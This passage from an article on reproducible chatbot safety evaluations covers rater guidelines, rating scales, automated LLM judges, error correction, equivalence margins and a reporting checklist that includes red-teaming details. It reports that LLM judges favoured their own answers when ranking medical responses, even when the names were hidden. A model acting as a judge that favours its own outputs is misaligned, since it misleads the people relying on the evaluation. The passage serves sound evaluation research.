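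An evaluation is also easier to repeat if the team saves the exact prompts and replies. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found that safety results change with the form of a request, for example when it mixes English and Chinese. A lab that paraphrases the prompts is therefore running a different test. For long conversations, other labs need the full transcripts to see what the first team judged, even if they have the exact opening prompt. The simulated teenager in *SAFE-Teen* responded to whatever the chatbot had just written, so a second run would produce different conversations.

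Mock and colleagues published their scoring guide and prompts but withheld the full scenarios and transcripts, because some involve requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse. That is a good reason to withhold them, but outsiders then can't rate the same conversations again. Evaluators could instead give vetted researchers access, though somebody would have to run and pay for the vetting.

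The record of settings should include the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation begins. In *SAFE-Teen*, the instructions about teenagers cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9% with the same chatbots and scenarios. A second team might be unable to explain an 18-point gap like this if the report gave only the chatbot's name.

Model names can also be ambiguous. Jafari and colleagues list the versions they tested, including "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which identifies one dated release, and "claude-4-sonnet", which gives no date. Papers should also give the exact version of any model that simulates users or rates replies. During the study described in *aipsy-judge* (2026), Google replaced the preview version of a Gemini model that the researchers were using as a judge.

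### Rules for borderline cases

Detailed written rules have the best experimental support of all these choices. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and all three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Same label, average pair of raters | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
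| Short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| Short definition and detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help at all, and many evaluations give raters little more than that. Raters apparently relied on their own opinions for whatever the definition didn't cover.

The experiment tested one set of guidelines on one kind of text. It shows that people who share detailed rules agree with each other, but not that two laboratories writing their own rules would agree. The results from Lee and colleagues' six pairs of researchers suggest that they often wouldn't. A team that wants others to repeat its result therefore has to publish the full guidelines, including examples of borderline cases.

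Good rules take a lot of work to write. Twelve clinicians contributed to *SAFE-Teen*, and its scoring guide went through 11 rounds of review, discussion and trial scoring. Long rules also take time to learn, and Röttger and colleagues point out that no set of guidelines can cover every case.

Having raters record which rule they applied can reveal gaps in the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most projects lose this information. A second team could use it to see whether two raters disagreed about the rule or about the reply. But recording a rule with each label takes longer, and raters may pick the label first and then look for a rule to justify it.

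### The scale

The evidence on rating scales is mixed. In the pilot for *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), one group answered a single yes-or-no question based on Maltese criminal law. Another answered several narrower questions, such as whether a comment was negative and whether it targeted a minority, and the researchers derived a yes or no from the answers. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.54 for the single question and 0.69 for the narrower ones.

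Other studies compared scales with different numbers of points and got conflicting results. *RECITE* (2026), a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials, compared an automated judge with human experts. Their agreement was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4 and only 0.29 on a yes-or-no question. This gap exaggerates the longer scale's advantage, because only the first figure gives credit for near misses. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether chatbots gave way when users pushed them. Its automated judge agreed with people better on two categories than on three, because most disputes were about cases where the chatbot partly gave way.

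The evidence therefore supports splitting a vague judgment into concrete questions more strongly than it supports any particular number of points on a rating scale. Bentley and colleagues' 30-item form takes this approach, but it takes longer to complete because each conversation requires 30 answers instead of one.

Showing raters a reference answer is riskier because it can shift their scores as well as make them more consistent. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowd workers score chatbot replies for readability and coherence. Some also saw a reference answer with a score of 100. When workers rated both qualities on one screen, the reference answer raised the intraclass correlation from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence, but it also raised the average score from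 59 to 73.

Raters who saw the reference were more consistent partly because the number 100 had shifted their scores in the same direction. A second laboratory that left out the reference might score the same replies 14 points lower. The gain in consistency isn't dependable either, because the reference slightly reduced consistency for readability when raters judged one quality at a time. Santhanam and colleagues call the study exploratory.

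### Choosing raters and deciding what they see

The evidence for training raters is weaker than the evidence for written rules, because none of the chatbot studies assigned some raters to training and others to none. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists practised together and still agreed poorly, while Bentley and colleagues' clinicians received regular feedback and agreed well. But the clinicians' alpha was 0.81 on the first 30 conversations and 0.77 on all 90, so feedback doesn't appear to have improved their agreement, though it may have kept their ratings from diverging.

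A pilot can at least show what kind of help raters need. Harvey and colleagues separate several causes of bad labels that need different remedies. If raters ignored clear instructions, retraining may help. If the instructions were ambiguous, the team has to rewrite them. If the item itself lacks necessary information, neither remedy will work. Managers often assume that the raters are to blame. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting the work of many raters and refusing to pay for it.

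The pilot should include the most serious cases. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their scores were on average 0.60 points from the panel's mean for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD. A pilot with only mild cases would have made the panel look more reliable than it was. The number of raters to hire must be calculated separately and depends on how much their personal standards vary.

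Hiding the chatbot's name from raters takes little effort, and many careful studies do it. The experimental evidence that names affect ratings comes from automated judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) put false model names on texts and found that this could reverse the ranking, with preference scores shifting by up to 50 percentage points. The argument for hiding names from human raters is that someone who trusts a company may read its chatbot's replies more generously. The evaluator also has to remove any names in the replies, and raters may still recognize the chatbot by its writing style.

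Hiding names doesn't remove every bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked eight answers to medical questions, including their own. They favoured their own answers by about 1.24 places when the names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced this bias by 0.09 places. The models were presumably responding to the style or content of the answers, so it is safer not to let a model judge its own answers.

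Raters also shouldn't see anyone else's verdict before recording their own. Santhanam and colleagues' result suggests that raters can shift their ratings towards a number shown on the screen. The clinicians who checked *SAFE-Teen*'s automated judge recorded their own ratings before they saw its marks.

Repeating some items shows how consistent raters are, though it doesn't make them more consistent. This is worth measuring because people changed about a quarter of their answers in some retests. One researcher said "I don't know that that's ever been done" when Harvey and colleagues asked about checking raters against themselves.

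### Analysis and release

Fixing the analysis in advance means writing down the threshold, the treatment of refusals, the rule for excluding raters and the main comparison before seeing the results. This prevents the analyst from picking the rule that gives the preferred answer, though it doesn't show which rule is better. Evidence from psychology that it makes findings more replicable is weak, so the support for it comes mostly from reanalyses, such as counting the refusals in Ford and colleagues' data in two ways. The team can still run other analyses if it labels them as unplanned.

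Teams that need to experiment with their method can do so on separate data. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared language models with the human raters in DICES. They tried out prompts on a set of 990 conversations and reported results for a different set of 350, so they could not tune the prompts to the conversations they reported on.

Individual ratings let other researchers do calculations that majority labels alone would not allow. Movva and colleagues randomly split 112 raters into two halves and found that the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95. They could also compare each person with the whole panel.

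Publishing individual answers can compromise raters' privacy. Removing names may not protect them when a panel consists of three psychiatrists and the paper describes their specialties and experience. Code numbers and broad demographic categories reduce the risk, but broader categories also make the data less useful. Raters should know before they start that their individual answers will be public.

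### Automated judges repeat themselves

Using a language model as the rater makes very large evaluations affordable. Mock and colleagues used one to score 32,555 conversations. Anyone with the same model and prompt can also repeat the rating, but the model's ratings can be consistent and still differ from human ratings.

In 2024, Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4's safety ratings of conversations in the DICES dataset correlated at 0.59 with the average of 112 human raters. The median rater's correlation was 0.51, so GPT-4 agreed with the average more closely than most individual raters did. The average of three random raters had a higher correlation, 0.72. When the prompt had GPT-4 give a rating without first analysing the conversation, its correlation was only 0.47, below the median rater's.

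GPT-4's disagreements with the panel were systematic. It labeled 27 conversations safe that most raters labeled unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given bland advice on a subject such as medicine, law or relationships. It labeled another 21 unsafe that most raters labeled safe, usually because of a stereotype or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. Running GPT-4 again wouldn't average out these differences, because it applied a different standard from the raters.

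Studies from 2026 measure consistency and accuracy separately. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of answers, and the other for 92%. Their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores from nine people. The people agreed with one another unusually well, at 0.97, so human inconsistency can't explain the gap. The result shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate, but it doesn't show that this is usual, because Tiwari tested only two small, older models on rating the quality of answers.

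Bentley and colleagues' four judges did much better on suicide safety. Each agreed with its own earlier runs at an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98 and with the clinicians' consensus at 0.77 to 0.82. But they caught only 77% to 85% of the 106 ratings where the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm". Because the judges are this consistent, a second run would probably miss most of the same cases.

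Agreement figures can also hide how little evidence there is on the hard cases. In *SAFE-Teen*, the automated judge matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 decisions, but most of these were only about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. The team checked the judge against people on only 58 decisions about how well the chatbot had responded, and alpha on those was 0.66. The failure rates for more than 32,000 conversations depend on this second kind of decision.

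*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six LLM judges gave the same verdict when a reply was translated into five other languages. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Command-A's verdicts on whether a reply was a refusal matched 99.9% of the time, but alpha was 0.00 because almost none of the replies were refusals. Some of the inconsistency may come from the machine translation rather than the judges.

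The choice of judge also affected the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give it, while the other judges were much more lenient. A second laboratory that used a different judge could get a very different unsafe rate from identical replies.

Judges do best when the question is concrete. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and one person who labelled 185 replies for unsafe compliance without seeing the judge's answers. That is good agreement, though a second person might have labelled the replies differently.

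### The human reference has to repeat too

A judge's measured accuracy depends on the people it is compared with. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look, states the general rule that agreement with a noisy reference can't exceed a ceiling set by the reference's own reliability. For correlations:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the human ratings)

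In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41, and a doctor's ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49. If 0.41 is the reliability of one doctor's ratings, even a judge that perfectly predicted a huge panel's average rating would correlate with one doctor at only √0.41, or about 0.64. The judge's 0.49 is about 77% of that maximum, so the judge is better than 0.49 suggests, but agreeing with doctors more than they agree with each other doesn't mean it is nearly perfect.

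Two random halves of the DICES panel correlate at 0.95, so a judge could reach a correlation close to 1 with the full panel. GPT-4's 0.59 therefore reflects real differences from the panel. Without a repeatable reference, nobody can separate the judge's mistakes from the raters'. Another laboratory could check the same judge against its own three raters and report a different accuracy. *aipsy-judge* relies on a single psychologist and acknowledges that it can't yet report any human agreement.

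If the reference is good enough, evaluators can correct the judge's rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample that both people and the judge have labelled to estimate how often the judge is wrong. The correction is:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of unsafe replies caught − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe replies, wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and flags 12.5% of all replies in an evaluation. The corrected unsafe rate is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%. But if the 80% was estimated from only 20 unsafe replies, the true share caught could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. The corrected rate could then be from about 9% to 14%, before allowing for uncertainty about false alarms.

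*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections are unstable with small samples, and that using one sample to correct several models' scores is risky. A judge's error rates can differ between chatbots, so evaluators comparing chatbots need human labels for each one, which reduces the money saved by using a judge.

### Two laboratories, 6.0% and 8.5%

Suppose laboratory A finds that 6.0% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, and laboratory B finds 8.5%. Each collected 1,000 ratings of different replies. If every rating is independent, the standard error of the difference is:

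√(0.060 × 0.940 / 1,000 + 0.085 × 0.915 / 1,000) = 0.0116, or 1.16 percentage points

The 95% interval is 2.5 ± 1.96 × 1.16, or 0.2 to 4.8 points. It excludes zero, so the laboratories seem to disagree.

Now suppose that each laboratory used 20 raters, who gave 50 ratings each, and that raters' personal rates of calling replies unsafe vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The ratings are no longer independent, so the standard error has to include the variation among raters in both laboratories:

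√(0.0116² + 0.05² / 20 + 0.05² / 20) = 0.0196, or 1.96 percentage points

The interval becomes −1.3 to 6.3 points. It includes zero, so the gap could easily come from which 20 people each laboratory happened to hire.

It would still be wrong to conclude that the laboratories got the same result, because the interval also includes a difference of 6 points. To claim that two results are the same, the laboratories need an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They should set it before seeing the results. If the margin is 3 points, the whole interval has to lie between −3 and 3:

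| 95% interval for B minus A | Conclusion with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|
| −1.5 to 1.9 | The same for this purpose |
| 0.5 to 2.1 | Different, but too little to matter |
| 0.2 to 4.8 | Different, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 3.4 to 7.2 | Different by enough to matter |
| −1.3 to 6.3 | Open |

A finding of "no significant difference" is especially weak evidence of agreement when studies are small. If each laboratory had collected only 50 independent ratings and found 3 and 6 unsafe replies, the rates would be 6% and 12%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to 17 points. The difference wouldn't be significant, even though one rate is double the other. Requiring the interval to fit inside an equivalence margin avoids this problem, because only a precise study can produce an interval that narrow.

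With 20 raters in each laboratory, the interval would extend at least 3.1 points on each side however many prompts they used, so even identical scores wouldn't establish equivalence. With 250 raters giving 20 ratings each, it would extend about 1.3 points, and results that differed by 1 point could be called equivalent.

The right margin depends on the decision, so no experiment can show that it is 3 points. That margin might suit a developer who expects a rate of about 6% and has a limit of 10%, but it would be too wide if the limit were 7%. It would be far too wide for rare and severe harms. If a chatbot gives lethal advice in 0.1% of replies, a thirtyfold increase would count as no change.

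### What to report

This list follows from the evidence and reasoning above, and nobody has tested it as a standard.

For ratings:

- the definition of harm, its threshold and the full guidelines
- the prompts and replies, or how to get access to them
- the model version, system prompt, settings and date
- how the team recruited, trained and paid the raters, and what they could see
- each rater's answers under a code number, with agreement between raters and on repeated items
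- an interval that allows for differences between raters and between prompts, and any equivalence margin
- for an automated judge, its version, prompt and error rates on each chatbot, and how well the human raters agreed

For red teaming:

- who the attackers were, and their instructions, pay and time limit
- the numbers of attackers, attempts and submissions, and how many tries each request allowed
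- what counted as success and who decided
- how often successful attacks worked again
- if nobody succeeded, the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, and whether the same team could break a model with a known flaw

For leaderboards:

- where the voters and prompts came from, and how the site paired the models
- the rules for ties, suspicious votes and corrections for style
- each model's number of votes, interval and range of possible ranks
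- a separate score from recent votes only
- how many unreleased versions each company tested
- the individual votes, with a code number for each voter
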